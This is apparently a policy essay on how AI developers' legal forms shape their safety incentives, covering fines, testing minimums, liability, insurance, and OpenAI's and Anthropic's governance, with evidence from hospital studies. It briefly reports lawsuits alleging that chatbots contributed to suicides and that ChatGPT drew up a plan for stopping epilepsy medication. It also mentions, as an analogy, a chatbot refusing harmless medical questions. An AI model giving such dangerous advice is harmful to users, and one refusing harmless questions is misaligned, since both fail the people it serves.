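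The penalty for each failure matters as well as the total. The readmissions penalty took only about 0.3% of Medicare's payments to hospitals. For the hypothetical developer with $60 billion in revenue, 0.3% would be $180 million, far more than the $1 million California can charge for a violation. Each extra readmission also raised the penalty by several times what the hospital earned from it. A flat fine for a missing report gives a developer no reason to do a little more testing once it has filed the report.

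### Requiring a minimum of safety work

The worst outcomes are too rare to penalise, so AI rules will often have to require work instead, such as a set number of weeks of testing before release. A regulator can check such work more easily than it can measure risk. But a developer already doing more than the minimum may come to treat the minimum as enough.

The invented numbers from the model of fines can illustrate this. Suppose each developer has planned 12 weeks of safety testing. With no fine, the for-profit company would do two of those weeks, the PBC four and the nonprofit eight. The table shows what would happen if a regulator set a minimum that every developer obeyed.

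| Rule | For-profit | PBC | Nonprofit | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Minimum of 3 weeks, and nobody cuts back | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Minimum of 3 weeks, and everyone does only the minimum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Minimum of 5 weeks, and nobody cuts back | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Minimum of 5 weeks, and everyone does only the minimum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A three-week minimum adds one week of testing at best and removes five at worst. A five-week minimum is better than no rule even if the nonprofit cuts back. The for-profit company improves under either minimum, as the least generous hospitals in Illinois did. The risk is that the nonprofit, which was testing the most, will do less.

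A legal minimum might lead a careful developer to cut back on testing. Its directors may have tested more partly because they feared that a court or the public would judge them careless, and with a legal minimum they know how much is enough. Investors who want an earlier release can also point to the minimum and ask why the company is spending more. A nonprofit has no shareholders to make that argument, so it may stay above the minimum more easily than a PBC. Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee this, though, since the hospitals that seem to have cut back in Illinois and Texas were nonprofits.

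A regulator could set the minimum well above what most developers already do. Illinois did not do this with its minimum for hospitals. A regulator could also require developers to look for risks and publish what they find. The closest hospital rules are the reporting rules and the needs assessments, neither of which specifies how much spending is enough. Both were associated with higher spending, but this is only a correlation. Nonprofit hospitals in some states could also lose a tax exemption, which most AI developers don't have.

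Illinois could impose its minimum on nonprofits alone because they received a tax exemption in return. But if a government placed extra safety duties only on AI developers with a nonprofit or public benefit form, it would make those forms more expensive without offering anything in exchange, and a developer could escape the duties by becoming an ordinary company. Applying the same minimum to every form would avoid this, and it would require the most new work from the developers that test the least.

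## Liability: who pays for harm, and whether the threat changes conduct

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a rule even if the breach hurt nobody, whereas liability requires a victim who sues the developer for damages. Damages depend on the size of the harm, and no AI law caps them, so they can far exceed state fines. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of its AI safety law.

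In principle, liability should produce about the right amount of care without any official deciding how much testing is enough. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will spend a dollar on safety whenever doing so prevents more than a dollar of harm. In practice, victims may not discover what harmed them or may be unable to prove it, and the payment comes years after the decision to skip a test. The developer also stops paying when it runs out of money.

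### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, for an expected loss of $5 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $1 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

Lawyers and economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a defendant takes too little care and takes up risky activities that it should avoid. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

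In Shavell's model, someone with assets *y* who might cause harm *h* chooses the amount of care *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*x + p(x) × min(y, h)*

Here *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises. The public would want *h* in place of *min(y, h)*. Suppose the developer has four possible safety budgets for a model that might cause $500 billion in harm. Spending nothing leaves a 1% chance of disaster, $0.2 billion lowers it to 0.5%, $1 billion to 0.2% and $2 billion to 0.1%. The best budget for the public is $1 billion, because it gives the lowest total of safety spending and expected harm, $2 billion.

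The developer's choice depends on its assets and on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers adequate, which in this example means $1 billion of safety work.

| Developer's assets | Safety budget under strict liability | Safety budget under a negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
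| $50 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The rules have different effects on the developer with $200 billion. Under strict liability, it doesn't raise its budget from $0.2 billion to $1 billion, because the extra $0.8 billion would cut its expected payment by only $0.6 billion. Under the negligence rule, the same increase removes its liability completely. Shavell found that, in general, a negligence rule works at lower levels of wealth than strict liability, because enough care lets the defendant avoid payment, while under strict liability care only makes payment less likely. But a court applying a negligence rule has to know how much care is enough, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

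A developer's ability to pay limits how much liability deters it, but doesn't limit the effect of a mission. In the earlier model of fines, each skipped week of testing causes $2 million of expected harm to other people. If damages covered all of that harm, the for-profit company would skip eight weeks instead of ten. If it could pay only a tenth of the damages, it would skip 9.8. The nonprofit with a mission weight of 3 skips four weeks even without liability, because its managers count the whole harm, including any part the nonprofit couldn't pay for. Legal form could therefore matter most for disasters that would bankrupt any developer, provided that the nonprofit form does lead to a higher mission weight.

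### What each legal form has to lose

Shareholders in an ordinary company or a PBC can lose no more than the value of their shares. The company can sell new shares to pay a judgment, so victims can collect up to roughly the value of the whole business, not just its cash. Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors in the same week that it settled with the authors. A company can raise money this way only while it is worth more than the claims against it. A disaster would also drive away customers and bring in regulators, so the company's value would fall just when it needed to sell shares.

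Companies can also reduce what victims can collect. One way is to borrow against their assets, because lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid from them before accident victims. Another is to rent computers, which leaves a developer with no data centres for a court to sell.

A nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, so it would have to pay damages, like a fine, from its reserves or by cutting its work unless it could borrow. Some of its money may be out of creditors' reach, because donors can restrict a gift to one purpose and some courts protect such gifts. Creditors also can't force a US charity into bankruptcy, although they can still pursue its other assets. A nonprofit has no owners to lose money if it collapses, but its managers would lose their jobs and their means of pursuing the mission. If managers care about the organisation's size and prestige, as Newhouse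 supposed, they may fear collapse as much as an owner fears losing shares.

The OpenAI Foundation combines the two forms. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI valued the Foundation's holdings at about $130 billion after the 2025 restructuring. Nearly all of that was its stake in OpenAI Group, so a judgment that destroyed the company would destroy most of the Foundation's wealth. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake but would lose only a small part of its wealth. The Foundation therefore has a stronger reason than most shareholders to avoid a catastrophic judgment, although its losses also stop once the company is worth nothing. Shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts, but plaintiffs have tried to hold others besides OpenAI Group liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) cites an earlier suit that names the Foundation, a holding company,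 OpenAI Group and the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The judgment-proof problem is smallest at the developers with no public mission in their charters. Google sells its own models, so a victim could sue a company worth trillions of dollars, mostly because of its other businesses. The same is true of Meta. On this count alone, a large ordinary company has better incentives than a stand-alone PBC or nonprofit.

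#### Insurance

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy insurance, even though insurance could in theory cover harm that exceeds the developer's assets. In the example of a 1% chance of $500 billion in harm, full cover priced at the expected harm would cost $5 billion, while an uninsured developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay $0.5 billion. Nine-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that the developer could otherwise leave to its victims.

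A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 on average. With compulsory cover of $500,000, it cuts the premium by $500. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Otherwise, taking more care doesn't lower the premium, and the cover weakens the incentive to be careful. An insurer can check whether an AI developer ran a test, but it would struggle to judge whether the test was good enough to catch a dangerous ability.

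As an alternative to compulsory insurance, Shavell considers barring anyone with too few assets from the activity. That keeps out the people with the least to lose, but also some whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is less than the full harm the activity could cause. Among AI developers, either requirement would be hardest for a nonprofit to meet, because it can't sell shares to raise the money. Compulsory insurance would also be limited by how much insurers can cover. A $250 billion policy for one developer would exceed what insurers worldwide pay out for natural catastrophes in a typical year.

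### When nobody could sue a nonprofit hospital

For decades, under the American doctrine of charitable immunity, a patient injured by a careless employee of a nonprofit hospital could not collect damages from the hospital, however rich it was. For-profit hospitals had no such protection.

*Changing the Common Law* (Caldeira, 1982) traces charities' immunity from lawsuits to an English decision of 1846. The highest court in Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 1871 for Massachusetts General Hospital, apparently unaware that English judges had abandoned it five years before. Other states followed. Judges feared that lawsuits would scare off donors and that a single large judgment could destroy a charity. In 1942 a federal appeals judge, Wiley Rutledge, pointed out that no statistics showed charities faring worse in states that allowed suits. Most states dropped the immunity over the following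 decades.

The change exposed one legal form, the nonprofit, to lawsuits at different times in different states, so it could have been a good test of whether liability makes nonprofits more careful. Researchers instead used it to test the critics' claim that lawsuits would make hospitals more expensive.

*The Impact of Changes in Judicial Doctrine* (Canon and Jaros, 1979) found that hospital room prices rose faster in states that ended immunity than in states that made no change. Caldeira doubted this result, partly because Medicare and Medicaid had pushed up hospital costs over the same years. He separately examined each of 24 states that ended immunity between 1951 and 1971, using the average price of a hospital bed from 1947 to 1974 and allowing for local incomes and the start of the federal programmes in 1966.

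| Change in bed prices after immunity ended | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Prices rose faster over the long term | 12 |
| One-off jump, then no lasting change | 3 |
| Both a jump and a faster long-term rise | 1 |
| No effect | 8 |

In Washington state, for example, prices had been rising by about $1.10 a year and then rose by about $1.70 a year. Timing explains much of the variation among states. The long-term rise sped up in 13 of the 15 states that ended immunity before 1966, but in none of the nine that ended it later. Three of those nine had a one-off jump, but Caldeira thought Medicare and Medicaid might have caused at least some of it. Caldeira concluded that the change in the law had no discernible effect on costs once hospitals were receiving federal money.

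Ending immunity may still have had an effect. Caldeira acknowledged that federal funding changed hospital finances so much that it could have hidden one. His method also compared each state only with its own past, and he had few years of data after the later changes. When he left Medicare and Medicaid out of the calculation, ending immunity seemed to raise long-term costs in 15 states, so the result depends heavily on how the model accounts for the federal programmes.

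Prices are also weak evidence about safety. A hospital would have charged more whether it began to pay for liability insurance or hired extra nurses to prevent accidents. The data would not reflect it if a hospital became more careful at no extra cost. The studies weaken the argument that liability would ruin nonprofits, but they don't show whether immune hospitals had been careless.

### Malpractice risk and ownership

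Later research on malpractice comes closer to measuring safety. In the 2000s several states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, which reduced how much a careless hospital could lose. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that some kinds of non-fatal harm to patients became more common after states adopted caps. So the threat of a lawsuit seems to prevent some injuries.

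The threat of lawsuits also causes waste. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes "defensive medicine", the unnecessary services that doctors provide because they fear being sued. According to research described by Michigan State University, hospitals' costs fell and patients became slightly less satisfied after states limited malpractice suits. The AI equivalent would be a chatbot that refuses to answer harmless medical questions because its developer fears a lawsuit.

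The most direct evidence on legal form comes from *Profits, Reputation, and the Risk of Medical Malpractice Liability* (Cho and Zhou, 2021), which compares how for-profit and nonprofit hospitals changed their medical spending between 1997 and 2006 as malpractice awards rose or fell and states limited lawsuits. Nonprofits adjusted their spending more than for-profits did, and the difference was larger among hospitals with better reputations for quality. An earlier version, *Response to the Risk of Service Liability*, attributes part of the gap to nonprofits' greater sensitivity to reputational damage.

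This departs from the model of fines, in which every form responds equally to a financial threat. In a malpractice case, a nonprofit pays damages and may also lose the support of donors and its local community. In that model's notation, *k* is above one, so a dollar of liability weighs more than a dollar saved. But if nonprofits add the most when lawsuits become more dangerous, they may also cut the most when a legislature caps damages.

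Spending is only a rough guide to quality, since some of it could have been defensive medicine. The study's explanation also rests on donors and local communities, which OpenAI and Anthropic now depend on much less than hospitals do. A developer funded by investment and subscriptions might have a nonprofit parent and still lack the pressure that made nonprofit hospitals respond.

### Selling the risk to someone with less to lose

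A company facing more lawsuits can become more careful, or it can restructure so that victims can collect less. American nursing-home chains did the latter when suits over neglect and abuse multiplied in the late 1990s. *Malpractice Laws and Incentives to Shield Assets* (Brickley, Lu and Wedig, 2017) covers 1998 to 2004, when lawyers were advising large chains to restructure or leave the states with the greatest liability risk.

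In those states, large chains sold many homes to smaller owners with fewer assets, little or no liability insurance and legal structures that protected them. The chains also became less likely to give their homes a shared brand name, which would have helped a plaintiff link a home to its parent company.

Both trends could have had other causes, such as low profits in those states. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences to compare the 12 states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2006 with the other states. In the five years after a cap, a home's chance of belonging to a large chain rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the earlier trend, and its chance of carrying a shared name rose by about 6 points. Since the shielding eased or reversed when the legal threat shrank, lawsuits were probably driving it.

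Large nursing-home chains are mostly for-profit, and the study did not compare them with nonprofits. This kind of sale would usually be harder for a nonprofit, because state attorneys general supervise the sale of charitable assets and the proceeds must stay in charitable use. But a nonprofit can still put a risky activity in a separate company, and many hospital systems consist of several legal entities.

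An AI developer could copy the chains by moving its riskiest product into a subsidiary with few assets, or by licensing a model to a small firm that then deals with the public. There is no good evidence that one has done so to avoid lawsuits. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI restructured mainly to attract investment. California legislators anticipated the problem in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Versions of the bill would have directed courts to disregard the boundaries between affiliated companies that had used their structure to avoid paying.

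### Lawsuits against AI developers

Most of the prominent suits over physical harm to users concern chatbots and suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several cases brought by families. The cases ended without a ruling on whether a developer is liable for what its chatbot tells a user.

OpenAI now faces the largest group of cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits in California. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible. Other suits allege different harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one in which parents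 say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept such arguments, every developer would face a smaller threat of damages, whatever its assets or legal form.

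States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. Iowa adds a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

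In these complaints, the states cite OpenAI's legal form as evidence. They list its "largely abandoned" nonprofit status, as Bernard and Hendrix put it, among the things that gave a false impression of safety, along with an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research. OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, Claims Journal reports. If the states win on this point, a public-spirited form will carry an extra legal risk, because a developer that advertises its mission can be sued for failing to live up to it. An ordinary company that promised nothing would be safer from that claim. Developers would then write more honest mission statements and perhaps publish fewer of them.

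#### Safety measures that followed

Developers have changed their products soon after being sued. Character.AI announced new protections in October 2024, after the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued it. A year later it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company promised parental controls within days and released them the next month.

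The order of events suggests that the suits influenced developers, but the same deaths brought news coverage and political pressure, which might have been enough on their own. The cases also don't show whether legal form affects a developer's response. OpenAI was still a capped-profit company under a nonprofit when the Raines sued, and it reacted quickly. But it had not put the controls in place before the suit, although nonprofit control was supposed to make such precautions more likely.

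### Which developers supported liability

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, from a developer whose breach of the law caused serious harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to replace enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

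Developers' positions on the bill did not match their legal forms. In August 2024 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status three months before Musk backed the bill. Only Anthropic's cautious support fits the idea that a mission in the charter makes a developer more willing to accept liability.

OpenAI and Anthropic split again in 2026, when both were PBCs. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or very large financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Both companies endorsed a different Illinois bill, which requires outside safety audits and became law in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

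Protection like that in SB 3444 changes less than it seems to for a judgment-proof developer. A company with $50 billion that caused $500 billion in harm could pay for only a tenth of it even without the bill. The bill would have removed liability for that tenth, which was the only part that gave the company a financial reason to be careful.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording in state chatbot bills that would exempt some of their key products. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

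### Do for-profit developers respond faster?

Some people in AI safety argue that companies improve safety only when lawsuits, fines or bad publicity threaten their income, so profit-seeking developers should respond to liability faster than mission-driven ones. The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI fit the first half of this argument. So does the fall in Tenet's share price four years before the company settled with the government. Shareholders can punish a company long before a court does, but nonprofits don't face this pressure because they have no shareholders.

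The argument that for-profits respond more strongly to the threat of liability is much weaker than the argument about who pays for harm. In the model of fines, an organisation that cares little about money responds to a financial threat just as strongly as one that cares more, and the nonprofit hospitals that Cho and Zhou studied reacted more than the for-profits. The nursing-home chains reacted strongly to lawsuits, but partly by selling homes to owners with less to lose, which protected the chains' assets and did nothing for residents.

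How quickly a developer responds to a lawsuit is also a poor measure of safety. A developer that tested its chatbot properly before release would face fewer suits and announce fewer quick repairs. An observer who counted repairs would rank it below a careless rival that fixed its product within a week of every death.

The lawsuits so far may be too small to test the argument. If each of the 33 coordinated suits cost OpenAI $10 million, the total would be $330 million, or about two days' revenue for the hypothetical developer that earns $60 billion a year. The state cases could cost far more, because consumer-protection laws usually set penalties per violation and a chatbot has millions of users. At $10,000 a violation, misleading 100,000 teenagers once each would cost $1 billion. A penalty that large would matter to a developer of any legal form, though a large developer could still pay it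 in full.

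## Changes of form and pressure from investors

A legal form restrains a developer only while the developer keeps it. OpenAI has had three forms since 2015, and xAI gave up its public benefit status after about a year. An organisation can also keep its form but hand its decisions to people who care less about the mission. American hospitals have done both often enough for economists to study the causes and effects.

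### Nonprofit hospitals that hired for-profit managers

Medicare's 1988 rule change made it much more profitable to record complications, but some hospitals took little advantage of it. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) asked whether those hospitals were more likely to end up under for-profit management.

A hospital's "room to upcode" is how much its average DRG weight would rise if it moved every patient in the bottom code of a pair to the top code. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Medicare patients and an average weight of 1.0, and 200 of the patients are in bottom codes that weigh 0.26 less than the matching top codes. Recoding all 200 would raise the average weight by 0.052 and the hospital's Medicare payments by about 5.2%. The median hospital's room to upcode rose from 1.3% in 1987 to 6.3% in 1988. Operating margins were typically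 below 2%, so this was a lot of potential revenue.

Of the 3,521 independent general hospitals in the United States in 1984, 725 had joined a hospital system, a group of affiliated hospitals, by 1996. Dafny and Dranove compared the hospitals that joined with those that stayed independent, excluding the smallest hospitals and church-run hospitals.

| Period | Independent hospitals studied | Joined a for-profit system | Joined a nonprofit system | Did more room to upcode predict joining a for-profit system? |
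|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | 2,616 | 132 | 127 | No |
| 1989–1992 | 2,320 | 76 | 64 | Yes |
| 1993–1996 | 2,214 | 137 | 203 | No |

Between 1989 and 1992, the fifth of hospitals with the most room were 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to join a for-profit system than the fifth with the least, a large difference given that only 3.3% of all the hospitals joined one. Room did not predict joining a nonprofit system in any period.

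The pattern rests on only 76 hospitals and is clear only for those with the most room to use the loophole. It is more believable, though, because hospitals with a lot of room in 1988 had not been joining for-profit systems at a higher rate in 1985–1987, so for-profit systems became interested in them only once the loophole was worth more.

Hospitals upcoded more after they joined. Over four years, their room for further upcoding shrank by almost one percentage point more than that of similar hospitals that stayed independent. The extra upcoding brought each hospital only about $67,000 a year, but 71% of the hospitals that joined had been losing money on their operations in 1988, and a manager willing to upcode could use other loopholes too.

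Most of these hospitals did not change owners. Of the 76, 44 were nonprofits and 28 belonged to governments. The great majority of hospitals that joined for-profit systems in these years signed contracts with hospital management companies, which ran the hospitals day to day while the hospitals' boards kept the buildings and the legal form. A researcher who sorted hospitals by legal form would have attributed the extra upcoding to a nonprofit.

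A nonprofit board might accept such a manager without wanting to game Medicare. Dafny and Dranove suggest that the board may not know how the company plans to raise revenue, or may see the contract as its last chance to keep the hospital open. Quorum, the largest of the management companies, ran more than 200 hospitals and paid $103 million in 2001 to settle charges that it had defrauded Medicare.

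The study also suggests how an organisation can become less scrupulous without anyone in it changing their mind. When managers pass up money, the organisation becomes more valuable to a buyer who would take it. The same applies to a careful AI developer that delays releases other executives would approve.

### What changed when hospitals converted

Hospitals that change their legal form usually do so when they are in financial trouble. If care gets worse afterwards, the cause could be the new form or the financial decline that led to it. A similar problem makes it hard to interpret the jump in pneumonia upcoding that Silverman and Skinner found at converted hospitals.

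Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, used state law to separate the two causes. Many states require a nonprofit hospital to get approval from the attorney general or a health agency before becoming for-profit. The researchers scored the obstacles in each state's laws from 1990 to 2020 and found that hospitals facing more obstacles were substantially less likely to convert. Because a hospital's finances do not determine its state's conversion law, researchers can use differences in those laws to estimate the effect of conversion itself.

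The data cover 5,064 hospitals that were nonprofit or government-owned in 1991, when the data begin, and 509 of them later became for-profit. Converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, where many patients cannot pay, and treated fewer patients on Medicaid. They cut intensive-care beds for trauma, psychiatric and lung patients, and added beds for surgical patients, who are more profitable. Their patients became less satisfied. Nearby nonprofit hospitals treated more emergency patients and so bore part of the cost of the conversions.

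Despite these changes, the converted hospitals did not become more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and lost public support. Herpfer and colleagues conclude that the public gets roughly as much from nonprofit hospitals as it puts into them through tax breaks and other support. Their estimates would be biased if strict conversion laws also changed hospitals in other ways, for example by making boards more cautious about cutting services.

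Evidence is mixed on whether converting hospitals to for-profit form increases deaths. The health economist Frank Sloan found in 2002 that deaths in hospital did not change after conversion, although more patients developed complications from pneumonia. A study he published that year with Gabriel Picone and Shin-Yi Chou found that more patients died in the first year or two after a conversion, but that most of this increase then faded. A later comparison by Karen Joynt and colleagues, covering 2003 to 2010, found better finances at converted hospitals and no difference in death rates. Sloan's two studies are compatible if some of the extra deaths happened after patients had gone home.

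Herpfer and colleagues also found that converted hospitals replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees. The services these hospitals cut were ones that a nonprofit hospital must offer to keep its federal tax exemption, so the exemption had probably kept hospitals offering them. OpenAI Group and Anthropic have no exemption to lose, so if boards and tax rules shape AI developers' decisions in the same way, the choice of directors matters more at these companies.

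When money runs short, a nonprofit can also drop expensive parts of its mission without converting to a for-profit. The economists David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and Christopher Ody studied nonprofit hospitals that lost part of their savings in the 2008 stock market crash. On average, the hospitals did not raise prices to make up the loss, but they did cut unprofitable services. A nonprofit AI developer that lost a major donor might likewise keep its charter and cut the safety research that brought in no revenue.

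### OpenAI's three forms

OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form in December 2015 partly to avoid any duty to maximise profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. When donations fell short, OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019 to bring in investors without giving up control. Staff moved from the nonprofit to the company and received equity. OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as if it were a donation. It also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not investors. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive for any reason connected with the mission.

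The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that would value the company at $80 billion or more, up from $29 billion earlier in 2023. Investors then backed away from buying those shares and considered valuing their own at zero. But money may not fully explain the employees' revolt, because many were loyal to Altman and the board told them little about why it had dismissed him. The chapter describes its account of the crisis as partly speculation.

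Investors later made some of their funding depend on OpenAI changing its legal form. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. No investor would have withdrawn a similar amount if OpenAI had abandoned its safety mission.

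In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a PBC in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. Former employees, academics and other charities objected. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

### What the attorneys general obtained

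An ordinary company can rewrite its charter if its board and shareholders agree. A charity cannot simply give its assets to private owners, because it holds them for a public purpose, and the state attorney general can go to court to protect that purpose. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's because it operated there, so either could have sued to stop the restructuring.

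They agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI. The main ones were these:

- When PBC directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can require the PBC to reduce a risk or halt a release.
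- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, and may observe the PBC's board meetings.
- OpenAI must take steps to reduce risks to teenagers.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first commitment goes further than ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit. In the model of fines, it sets the weight on money to zero for safety decisions. Directors who obeyed it would do all the safety work that prevents any harm, whatever it cost. But in practice directors also decide which questions count as safety questions, and they can usually describe an early release as a commercial matter.

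The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control better than its money. They accepted the end of the profit cap, which also ended the nonprofit's claim to all profits above the cap. In exchange, the nonprofit got a 26% stake and a warrant for more shares. Its control depends on its directors, most of whom sit on the company's board as well. A safety committee can halt a release, but if the staff objected, its members could face a revolt like the one the board faced in 2023.

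When a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company, charity regulators have usually obtained money for charity rather than control of the company. When the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California converted in the 1990s, state regulators made it put more than $3 billion into new charitable foundations, which fund health programmes but do not run the insurer. The OpenAI settlement is unusual because the charity still appoints the company's board.

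This extra regulator clearly changed OpenAI's structure, since OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control after talking to the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. There is less evidence that it changed OpenAI's conduct on safety. In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to chatbots, the two attorneys general pressed OpenAI by letter on the safety of its products. OpenAI released its parental controls later that month, but the Raine family had already sued, so it is impossible to know how much the letter mattered. The states that sued OpenAI in 2026 relied mainly on laws against deceiving consumers, which would apply to an ordinary company too.

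Private enforcement has failed so far. Musk's suit against OpenAI sought $150 billion (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He lost because he filed too late, so the result did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The attorneys general remain the only outsiders with a clear right to enforce that purpose, and they have many other charities to supervise.

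OpenAI has since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as O'Brien reported. A listing would not end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but it would add many shareholders who bought at a high price and expect growth, and let more staff sell their shares.

The hospital evidence gives some reason to value review by attorneys general. Laws that let them veto conversions made conversions rarer, and conversions led hospitals to cut services for people who could not pay. But this protection applies only to developers that start as charities. A founder who saw what OpenAI went through might prefer to start as a PBC, which has no charitable assets for a state to protect. Anthropic could stop being a PBC without an attorney general's approval, since Delaware's default rule requires only a proposal from the board and a majority of shareholders' votes.

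### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

Anthropic tried to solve the problem without a charity. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it set up the Trust to give directors the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The Trust would also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. By the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's calculation, Anthropic had raised enough by the first half of 2024 to give the Trust a majority by 2025. But the Trust still lacked a working majority in early October 2026.

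Another weakness is that hardly anyone can discipline the trustees. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries. The chapter reports that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue to enforce the trust. Shareholders have a reason to sue trustees who cost them money, but not trustees who allow an unsafe product that is profitable.

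For the Trust's first three years, outsiders could not judge its strength because Anthropic had not published the full terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. The share offering forced Anthropic to disclose much more.

#### What the 2026 filing shows

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, of which the public can buy only Class A. Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells, and the founders' single share carries the rest. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share generally follows the split among Class A votes, so public shareholders would decide the outcome.

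Lichtenberg reports that the large technology companies that invested in Anthropic, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters but no financial rights. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect most of the board. This status lets the company opt out of some requirements for independent directors (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

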